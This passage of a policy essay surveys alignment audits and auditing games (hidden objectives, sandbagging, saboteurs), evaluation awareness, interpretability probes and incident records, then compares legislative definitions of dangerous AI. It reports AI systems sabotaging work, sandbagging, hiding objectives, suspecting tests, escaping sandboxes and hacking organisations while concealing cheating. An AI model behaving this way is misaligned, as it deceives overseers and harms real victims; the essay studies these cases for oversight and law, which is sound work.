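In a behavioral test, evaluators give a model an opportunity to misbehave and count how often it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants inside a simulated frontier AI company. The setting is sensible because a model that sabotages safety research could undermine the work meant to detect such behavior.

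A model can score well on such a test because it failed to notice the situation being tested. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an automated auditor ran models through 16 scenarios covering four kinds of behavior, and another model graded each run from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as a clear violation. One scenario tested whether a model facing a shutdown would copy itself elsewhere. Several of the comparison models scored zero, but the evaluators read the transcripts and found that these models had never considered copying themselves because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would cut their work short. A regulator who saw only the scores couldn't tell these models from well-behaved ones, and a more capable successor might well notice the shutdown.

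UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities for the study behind *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and they disagreed about whether honeypots, which are staged opportunities for misbehavior, produce meaningful evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the whole field lacks a stable scientific consensus. If an agency refused a permit because of a honeypot result, the developer would probably be able to find a respectable expert who would dismiss that result.

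Even a careful audit counts only the failures it finds, so the more it misses, the better aligned the system looks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) expresses this as a formula. If a system handled *C* tasks properly and had *U* unnoticed failures, its true alignment is *C*/(*C* + *U*). If an audit uncovers a share *p* of those failures, the audited figure is on average *C*/(*C* + *pU*). With 900 good results and 100 hidden failures, true alignment is 90 percent. An audit that uncovers 40 of the failures gives a figure of 95.7 percent, and one that uncovers only 10 gives 98.9 percent.

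An auditor who knows *p* can correct for this by dividing the number of failures found by *p* (40/0.4 = 100). If *p* is unknown, the audited figure is only an upper limit on true alignment. If audits also become less sensitive as systems grow, the audited figure can stay level while true alignment falls toward zero. The formula doesn't cover every audit, and the paper notes that an audit of the hardest cases can make a system look worse than it is. A regulator who wants more than an upper limit needs to estimate *p*, and the obvious way is to hide a known number of flaws and see how many the auditors find.

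### Auditing games

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the scoring used to train models, and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This was encouraging, since the model had been trained to resist discovery. But the teams weren't given any harmless models, so the experiment couldn't show how often they would have wrongly concluded that one had a hidden objective.

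UK AISI and its partners added harmless decoys, and the investigators did much worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team prepared two sandbagging models, which hid some of their ability, and three benign models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart. It caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

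Taylor and colleagues warn that results from a single team and so few models can't provide reliable error rates. They also made the sandbagging models deliberately, as a malicious developer might, and a flaw that arises by accident could be easier to find. Perhaps their most useful finding was that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The training sometimes improved benign models too, so improvement is weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. But a developer could still use it to remove sandbagging, by training every model this way before a capability test without first deciding which ones need it. UK AISI adds in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that the method may not suit open-ended tasks, where a perfect answer is hard to demonstrate, and that outside testers don't always have the access it requires.

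Anthropic's auditors did far better in January 2026 on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behavior, and a researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

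Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of them hid the evidence, and two saboteurs had average scores much like those of the benign models. Both would probably have passed a statutory test based on the average score. This is an argument for leaving some room for an examiner's judgment, though the result would then depend on who the examiner is.

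A perfect score on five models doesn't prove much statistically either. The models weren't a random sample of saboteurs and benign models. Even if they had been, after catching all three saboteurs with no false alarms on the two benign models, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent and the false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent, each at 95 percent confidence.

Automated auditors make larger samples possible. The auditor in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 flawed models. They used two methods to plant 14 behaviors, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what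 was wrong with it, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent on the hardest, where no tool helped much.

These rates probably overstate how well license examiners would detect misalignment. Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, and an auditor can succeed with nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, but nine false accusations would be unacceptable from a license examiner. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that narrow, deliberately planted flaws are easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training. They don't know which of their groups future frontier models will most resemble, and the difference could more than double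 or halve the expected detection rate.

Only one of these studies fixed its false-alarm rate in advance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) adapts a method from educational testing to detect models that deliberately distort their results. The method checks whether a set of answers forms a plausible pattern. The researchers set the threshold so that 10 percent of 171 genuine models would trigger a false alarm. The method caught 80 to 100 percent of runs for two kinds of distortion. For another kind, it caught 18 to 70 percent, depending on how the researchers framed the instruction to distort. With 10 percent false alarms, the higher rates meet the sorting condition in at least two of the three worked cases, while 18 percent meets it in none. The regulator would therefore need to know in advance which kind of distortion to expect.

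| Study | What the auditors faced | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One model with a hidden objective | 3 of 4 teams | No benign models |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training was allowed | 2 sandbagging models, 3 benign | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, researcher with automated auditor | 3 overt saboteurs, 2 benign | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 56 models with planted behaviors | 35.5% of runs | No benign models |
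| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | The same 56 models | 58% of runs | No benign models |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | Deliberately distorted results | 18–100% of runs, by kind | 10%, set in advance |

Outside confirmation is also scarce. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study of its central claim. This was a small pilot with a single coder, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is below 28 percent. The researchers are candid enough, since nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations properly, but they don't often check one another's results. An agency that adopted one of these tests would be among the first to check it.

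### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness makes all these error rates less reliable. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic's own assessment found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the models' real-world behavior harder to predict.

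A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting differently because of it. Anthropic tried to measure whether this awareness affected behavior by having an AI investigator examine the model's internal computations during its audits and a second model score what the investigator found. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, taking them from Anthropic's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's testing. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior.

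A small example shows why the objection is serious. Suppose an evaluator stages 100 situations, and the model suspects a test in 96 of them and misbehaves in three. If suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, the evaluator can expect it to misbehave about 3 percent of the time in ordinary use. But if all three cases came from the four situations in which it suspected nothing, it misbehaved in 75 percent of those. To learn how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, the evaluator has to find enough of these situations and recognize them, and both get harder as the model suspects a test more often.

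The bias can also run the other way, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be less careful. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI test of hacking skill in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

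Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, but passing a test is much weaker evidence of alignment than it was before models could recognize tests. Detection rates from auditing games need a similar caveat. Treutlein and colleagues leave saboteurs that can recognize an audit for future work, so their detection rate of three out of three applies only to models that don't adjust their behavior when an auditor is watching.

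Developers have to make decisions anyway, so they combine different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, based on alignment tests and on experience with earlier models and deliberately adversarial training. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described only what had changed since the previous argument. It accepted that the model's greater abilities weakened the support from alignment tests, but considered its conclusion secure on other grounds. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees about the level of risk but worries that a company arguing in small steps can dismiss each change and keep using an argument after it has stopped being credible. A regulator who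 approved each model by comparing it with the previous one would run the same risk.

### Results that did tell models apart

Alignment tests do measure something. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. The models could solve most of the tasks only by leaving it. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

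| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With this many scenarios, chance can't explain a fall from 39 percent to 3.1 percent, or from roughly 700 cases to 56, though it could easily explain the gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The test clearly measures something that differs between models, and a developer choosing between two versions would be foolish to ignore the results.

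The cause of the fall is less clear, because Mythos 5.2 also suspected tests most often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested when they studied the July incident, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. Better training would be a reason to approve the newer models and recognizing the test would not, but the percentages are the same either way. They also come from a single type of temptation, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to stay inside a sandbox is also more honest about its mistakes.

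In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after alignment tests, Reuters reported. This is good evidence that a developer can act on an unwelcome test result, even at some commercial loss. It doesn't establish the tests' error rate, because nobody knows how many flawed models passed similar tests, or whether a shelved model would have caused harm if released. A licensing agency would have the same difficulty. It would eventually discover some of the dangerous models it had cleared, but it would have almost no evidence of which blocked models were safe.

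### Looking inside the model

Because a model's behavior can mislead an examiner, researchers also study the computations behind it. This is called interpretability, and its tools read or alter the numbers that pass through a model as it works. In 2026, these tools picked up signs of concealment during testing of early versions of Mythos Preview, in a case where the model's visible conduct looked harmless, as described in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Another 2026 result, mentioned in the roundup *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, came from a technique that turns internal activity into readable descriptions. It revealed that Opus 4.6 had suspected it was being tested but hadn't said so.

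Certifiers need to know how often such tools are wrong, and the available figures are not good. Taylor and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognize deception from a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also flagged innocent behavior in others, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them. On AuditBench, tools that look inside the model did worse overall than the best tools that only prompt it. One, meant to make models more honest, lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent, because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

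The internal tools did help on some of the easier models. The investigator found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. But two of the prompting tools raised this to 15 of 16 without using the model's internal activity. On the models trained most thoroughly to resist questioning, which seem to be the ones a regulator would most need help with, the internal tools made the investigator slightly less successful on average.

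This also affects the 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2, which comes from an internal reading and is only as accurate as that reading. A drafter could reasonably require developers to investigate when an internal reading looks suspicious, because a false lead would only take up some researchers' time. To accept a clean reading as proof of alignment, the drafter would need to know how often such readings detect flaws that nobody planted. UK AISI also notes that the more promising methods require deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often get.

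### Records of real use

Records avoid some of these problems because they show what a model did when it had real work to do, but they are also enormous. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, largely from tests and training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all the known cases again offers some reassurance, but the people who designed the larger search already knew what those cases looked like.

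So a company that had every transcript took about seven months to find a break-in by its own model. An inspector with less access and fewer computers would hardly be faster unless the law required the developer to search and report. Automated monitoring of a model as it works could shorten the delay. But UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. The institute's pre-release tests also indicate that several properties monitors depend on are weakening.

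Before a release, developers can also replay real past conversations to a new model and see what it does. Research cited in the May and June roundup found that this measures misbehavior more accurately, presumably in part because real requests look less like a test. The method can't include requests that nobody has made yet, which is a drawback when a new model's main attraction is that people will give it harder work.

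Records of how models behaved have already led one developer to raise its estimate of the risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in security tests. Anthropic could learn this from the record only after its models had misbehaved. That delay is tolerable when the harm is a break-in that the victim can repair, but a regulator could not wait for the same kind of evidence about a catastrophe.

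## Defining the dangerous system in statutory words

An examiner can't test for dangerous systems until a legislature has defined them. Drafters can define danger by the outcome a system might cause, by how it behaves, or by what it can do. Four cases show the differences.

- A chatbot ignores an instruction to answer in three bullet points and writes a paragraph instead.
- In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that they had accessed four other services too, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent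 AI* reports.
- A general-purpose model turns out to be good at designing useful proteins.
- A hypothetical model has aims that its developer did not intend. It has never acted on them, and it has passed every test.

A law that sorts well would leave the chatbot and the protein designer alone and stop the other two.

### Danger as an outcome

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a system that can do most of the mental work people do. They define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025) that a ban has to operate before the harm. If extinction is what makes a system illegal, nobody will be left to enforce the law once a company breaks it. Hernandez would prohibit the features that make the catastrophe possible, as other laws already do.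 European authorities can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has exploited it, and an American exporter who supplies restricted software without a license commits an offense regardless of intent.

This is decisive against a law that applies only after the harm has occurred. But the campaigners wrote "could", and legislatures often prohibit conduct that merely could cause harm. Drunk driving is illegal even when the driver gets home safely. The House's FRONTIER Act likewise requires only a "foreseeable and material risk", so it can apply before anyone is harmed. Proving the risk is the harder problem. A prosecutor can point to a driver's blood alcohol level and to records of how often drunk drivers crash. To show that a particular model could lead to extinction, the prosecutor would have to call experts who disagree about whether any model could.

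Hernandez also expects companies to exploit vague wording. Courts interpret vague words every day, but society survives if a jury mistakes manslaughter for murder. Hernandez estimates that multinational companies, by arranging their taxes to stay just inside the law, get away with perhaps 80 percent of what legislators meant to prevent. A ban on extinction-level AI would offer very little protection if developers could avoid it to the same degree.

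Some readers of the article replied that a campaign slogan and a statute do different jobs. One noted that supporters of the U.S. assault weapons ban campaigned with a short phrase, while the act itself listed particular makes, features and magazine sizes. Hernandez accepted the distinction but said campaigners still need to be able to tell a lawmaker exactly what they want to prohibit. Another reader saw the same law as a warning, arguing that much of the list concerned whether a rifle looked military, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A court could easily apply the list, but many of its details had little to do with how dangerous a gun was.

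For a better model, Hernandez turns to nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometers. Hernandez suggests, only as illustrations, that the AI equivalents might be the ability to replicate without help, to acquire resources on a large scale or to deceive systematically. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but AI drafters have no comparable figure to work from because, as one commenter pointed out, nobody knows the critical mass for AGI.

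A ban advocate proposed numerical limits anyway in a reply on Hernandez's site. One would prohibit training any model that its developer expects to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The advocate admitted that the limits might be too strict or too lax and preferred to err on the side of caution. The MMLU limit is easy to check, but the test measures knowledge, not danger, and a developer could train a model to miss a few questions and score 85 percent.

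### Danger as behavior

Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), describes danger mainly through behavior. Its testing program would estimate how likely each advanced system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". One kind of incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system does any of seven things.

| The system... | What an examiner has to know | An ordinary case that may also fit |
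|---|---|---|
| "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" | The instruction and the result | The chatbot that ignores a formatting instruction |
| "deviates from rules" its designers or operators set | The rules and the result | A shop's chatbot that grants a refund one day late |
| alters rules or safety constraints "without authorization" | Who approved which change | A coding agent that raises its own spending limit by a dollar |
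| "operates beyond the scope intended" | What the designers had in mind | The protein designer, if they had only writing in mind |
| "pursues goals that are different from those intended" | The system's goals | A game program that chases points and never finishes the race |
| "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" | What the system did to the mechanism | A cleanup program that deletes its own activity log |
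| "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity" | The behavior and the harm | None |

The first item covers ordinary software errors. It also fits language models badly, because nobody wrote their behavior as a program. A model's "programming" could mean its weights, in which case nothing it does is contrary to its programming, or what its designers wanted, in which case every result they dislike is. The fourth item can count a benefit as a loss of control, since an unexpected ability to design proteins may well go beyond what anyone intended.

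The fifth item, misalignment itself, exactly describes the hypothetical model with hidden aims. But an examiner must know a system's goals to compare them with the intended ones. In the auditing games, researchers could check the auditors' answers only because they had planted the goals themselves.

A defender of the bill could fairly reply that a court might read the first six items as covering only harmful behavior, because the seventh, the only one that mentions harm, begins with "otherwise". The defender could add that the definition sets what a testing program counts and doesn't block anything, so recording a formatting error as an incident does no damage to the company that made the chatbot.

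Overcounting can still distort the results. Suppose that in a million tasks one model makes 20,000 formatting errors and subverts a shutdown twice, while another makes 10,000 formatting errors and subverts a shutdown 200 times. The first has 20,002 incidents and the second 10,200, so the second appears about half as risky although it subverts shutdowns 100 times as often. The drafters could prevent this with one sentence requiring the program to report each kind of incident separately. They should be more careful about reusing the definition in a later licensing law, where a formatting error might count against a permit.

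S. 2938 defines "scheming behavior" more narrowly, as behavior to deceive human designers or operators, including by hiding a system's "true capabilities and objectives" or by attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown. This definition excludes the formatting chatbot and the protein designer. But to show that a model hid its true objectives, an examiner would again have to know what they were. Inspectors can sometimes find hidden capabilities by training the model on a correct demonstration, as UK AISI's sandbagging experiment showed, but they have no equivalent method for finding hidden objectives.

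The Hugging Face case is easier because the agents stated their intentions in messages to one another. Without those messages, investigators would have had to infer an attempt to deceive from the agents' actions, which is harder because a confused system may also leave a misleading record.

A definition based on deceit can also miss recklessness. In its September assessment of the Claude break-ins, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The definition of scheming would therefore probably cover the OpenAI agents but not the Claude models, although both entered real organizations' computers without permission. The victims would have little reason to care about this difference, but it might help someone predict the next incident.

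The FRONTIER Act recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (or their alteration or theft), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model, and some deception by a model. Deception counts only if the model uses it against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk."

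These conditions exclude trivial cases, but each is open to dispute. A model that deceives only its customers doesn't meet the first. The second protects honest testing, since otherwise a developer who ran more honeypots would have more incidents. This exception probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a hacking test that apparently wasn't meant to elicit concealment, but a company's lawyers could argue that hacking and hiding it are parts of the same behavior. Applying the third condition requires showing that the deception reveals a higher chance of a catastrophe, though nobody agrees what the chance was before.

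The FRONTIER Act sets no such conditions for "loss of control," and its definitions don't explain the phrase. A regulator could read it as broadly as S. 2938 does or limit it to a model that nobody can shut down. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, partly resolves this ambiguity by counting a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. That test is much easier to apply, but it would exclude the Hugging Face break-in from that category unless somebody got hurt.

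### Danger as capability

The EU AI Act bases its definition of "systemic risk" on what a model can do. In the abridged version that Hernandez quotes, the risk comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The harm to people's health, safety or rights, or to society more broadly, must be reasonably foreseeable and "propagated at scale". Hernandez calls this a workable definition. Officials can apply it without knowing a model's aims, so a developer can't avoid it by insisting that the model is aligned.

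The definition is also very broad. It has no threshold like the FRONTIER Act's 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the same phrase can cover an engineered plague and a wave of false news stories. That would be far too loose for a ban, but it matters less if the models covered only face extra testing and paperwork. A mistaken classification then costs the developer money, but the public still gets the model, so in terms of the sorting condition, the false block does little harm.

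The EU Act also contains prohibitions, but these describe uses, such as scoring people on their behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet. Hernandez objects that a company may still build such systems internally, and that enforcement comes only after deployment, mostly through fines. But the prohibitions apply as soon as a company puts a system on the market, which can be before anyone is harmed. An official can also recognize a social-scoring system without knowing anything about its alignment, because someone decided what the system was for. Nobody decides that a system will be misaligned, so the official has no similar decision to examine.

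Sanders and Casar's bill would ban AI systems based on their abilities alone. Sanders announced it on September 3, but the sponsors did not publish the full text until September 23, with a release that Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces. Their description of superintelligence changed in the meantime. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" people's across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that could easily be modified to reach that level. The release describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A model that equals people in many fields and surpasses them in a few fits only the first description.

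A ban on models that exceed people in most domains requires a list of domains. Suppose a regulator names ten, and a model exceeds people in six. If the regulator splits each of the other four in two, the same model exceeds people in only six of 14 and becomes legal. The regulator also has to choose which people to compare the model with, because it may be better at chemistry than the average adult but worse than the average chemist.

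The other half of the definition covers a system with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government," in the release's words. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the ability to plan and carry out such acts. Defining the outcome as an ability answers Hernandez's objection about timing, since a system can have the ability without using it, but it doesn't supply a test. Evaluators can check whether a model can break into a simulated company network, but they can't stage the overthrow of a government. They would have to measure partial abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, and then judge when these are sufficient in combination.

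S. 2938 also defines superintelligence, but only so its testing program can study the prospect. Its definition requires three traits together: long autonomous operation, performance at or above human level in most domains, and the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly evade control. The Sanders–Casar definition joins its two parts with "or", so meeting either is enough. A system that surpassed people at everything but couldn't modify itself would be superintelligent under the Sanders–Casar ban but not under S. 2938.

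Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. This is close to what Hernandez asked for, which was to prohibit precursors instead of the catastrophe. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

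Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the prohibited traits. The release supports this reading, since it warns that existing models can create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. The sponsors could answer that they mean to stop such systems, and Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But the capacity to deceive humans is a poor dividing line, because a chatbot that can write convincing dialogue for a con artist has it, whether or not it ever lies to its user. If drafters narrow the wording to models that tend to deceive, examiners would again have to test alignment.

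A system's ability to help with weapons is easier to test, but it depends partly on the same knowledge as medicine. The FRONTIER Act handles this overlap better than a bare list of capabilities would, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers assistance with a weapon only if that assistance is "not publicly available" and could foreseeably contribute to mass harm. The protein designer would fall outside the definition unless someone could show how its abilities could realistically lead to a weapon.

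One commenter on Hernandez's article would reverse the definition and treat every system as AGI unless it is verifiably incapable, for instance because it was trained only on protein structures. Another replied that by this logic a glass of tap water is a nuclear weapon. That reply understates the proposal's merit, since officials can often recognize clearly harmless cases before they understand the dangerous ones. But the proposal would exempt only narrow models. A general model that designs proteins would need special approval, as would almost every other system people use for a wide range of tasks.

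### The four cases compared

The table applies each wording to the four cases. "Covered" means that the words describe the system, even if nobody could establish the facts.

| Wording | Chatbot that ignores a format | Hugging Face agents | Protein designer | Hidden aims, clean record | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign wording: could lead to extinction | Missed | Disputed | Disputed | Covered if capable enough, but hard to prove | Before in principle, but proof may come only after |
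| S. 2938: loss-of-control scenario | Caught | Caught | Caught if outside the intended scope | Covered, but the aims are invisible | Can be before, in testing; blocks nothing itself |
| S. 2938: scheming behavior | Missed | Caught | Missed | Covered if it hides its aims, but these are invisible | Can be before, in testing; blocks nothing itself |
| FRONTIER Act: critical safety incident | Missed | Probably caught, as loss of control | Missed | Missed | After an incident, perhaps before a catastrophe |
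| FRONTIER Act: catastrophic risk | Missed | Caught if a similar attack could foreseeably do mass harm | Caught only with a foreseeable path to a weapon | Missed unless other evidence shows danger | Before |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Missed | Probably caught | Caught if harm at scale is foreseeable | Caught if its abilities create such a risk, whatever its aims | Before |
| Sanders–Casar: exceeds people in most domains | Depends on overall ability | Depends on overall ability | Depends on overall ability | Caught if able enough, whatever its aims | Before |
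| Sanders–Casar: could disempower humanity | Missed | Disputed | Disputed | Covered if able enough, but no direct test exists | Before |
| Sanders–Casar: precursor traits | Caught if it can deceive people | Caught | Caught if it could help with weapons | Caught if it has any of the traits | Before |

The Hugging Face agents are the easiest to catch because they left evidence of what they did, while the model with hidden aims has left none. S. 2938 describes that model's fault most accurately, but no examiner can yet apply the description reliably. The wordings that could stop the model in time are based on its abilities, so they would also stop an equally capable model with no hidden aims.

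### How legal words drift from their purpose

A definition that fits when a law passes may not fit for long. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains this with an idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win a boat race in a video game, but they rewarded it for scoring points because points were easier to measure. The program drove in circles to collect bonuses, crashed into other boats and never finished the race. Legislators also have a purpose that they can't write down completely, so they use a proxy. A law is misspecified if the proxy, as officials and courts apply it, fails to serve the purpose.

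Some misspecified laws cover too much. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorization. Read literally, it covers anyone who checks social media at work against company policy or shares a password in breach of a website's terms. Prosecutors charged people for breaking website terms and workplace rules before courts narrowed the law's meaning.

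The first two items in S. 2938's federal definition of a loss-of-control scenario both cover any breach of instructions written by a private company. An operator who gives a system 500 rules will probably record more of these scenarios than one who gives the same system five. If the number of recorded scenarios ever affected permits, developers would have a reason to write fewer rules.

Other laws leave loopholes. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never legally in orbit. The Soviets accepted a better-worded ban in 1979. A developer whose model is near the "most domains" threshold could similarly train it to perform badly in a few fields that its customers don't need, or sell two models that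 each surpass people in half of the domains.

Technology can also change after legislators write a law. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 expecting digital tape recorders to become common, and its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything on a computer's hard drive. In less than six years, MP3 players, which copied music from hard drives, had made the act obsolete. A federal appeals court held that the act didn't apply to one of these players, while acknowledging that the decision would make the law largely ineffective.

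The FRONTIER Act's incident definition may have a similar weakness, because it refers to "a frontier model" that deceives its developer. More than a thousand agents coordinated at Hugging Face. If each agent in a group leaves out a small part of the truth, a court may have to decide whether any single model deceived anyone.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that drafters use fewer proxies, review the rules often and state their purpose clearly in the text. A statement of purpose takes little effort to write and would help a court interpret an unclear phrase such as "loss of control", but it may not help when the wording is clear but wrong. In the MP3 case, the court rejected readings that contradicted the law's plain language, even though they might have saved the law. Using fewer proxies is also difficult when the target is a system's goals, which nobody can measure directly.

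Replacing a measure that no longer works may not be enough either. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that metrics degrade once developers optimize against them, and that regulators who respond with a new benchmark each time are treating a general problem as a series of local ones. It calls for oversight that can detect when its own metrics are losing accuracy. For a statutory definition, this could mean checking regularly whether the systems it covers are still the ones that cause trouble.

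A commenter who works in Tokyo suggested to Hernandez another way to deal with companies that exploit precise wording. According to the commenter, Japan's tax authority keeps some lines vague and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but these don't protect anyone who uses a loophole in bad faith. An AI regulator with the same powers could punish a developer who trained a model to fail in a few convenient domains, but it would have more trouble with the model that has hidden aims. A tax official who knows a law's purpose can usually tell whether a transaction defeats it, but an AI official could know that the legislature wanted aligned systems and still be unable to tell whether a particular model was aligned.

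## Using computing power and company size as the dividing line

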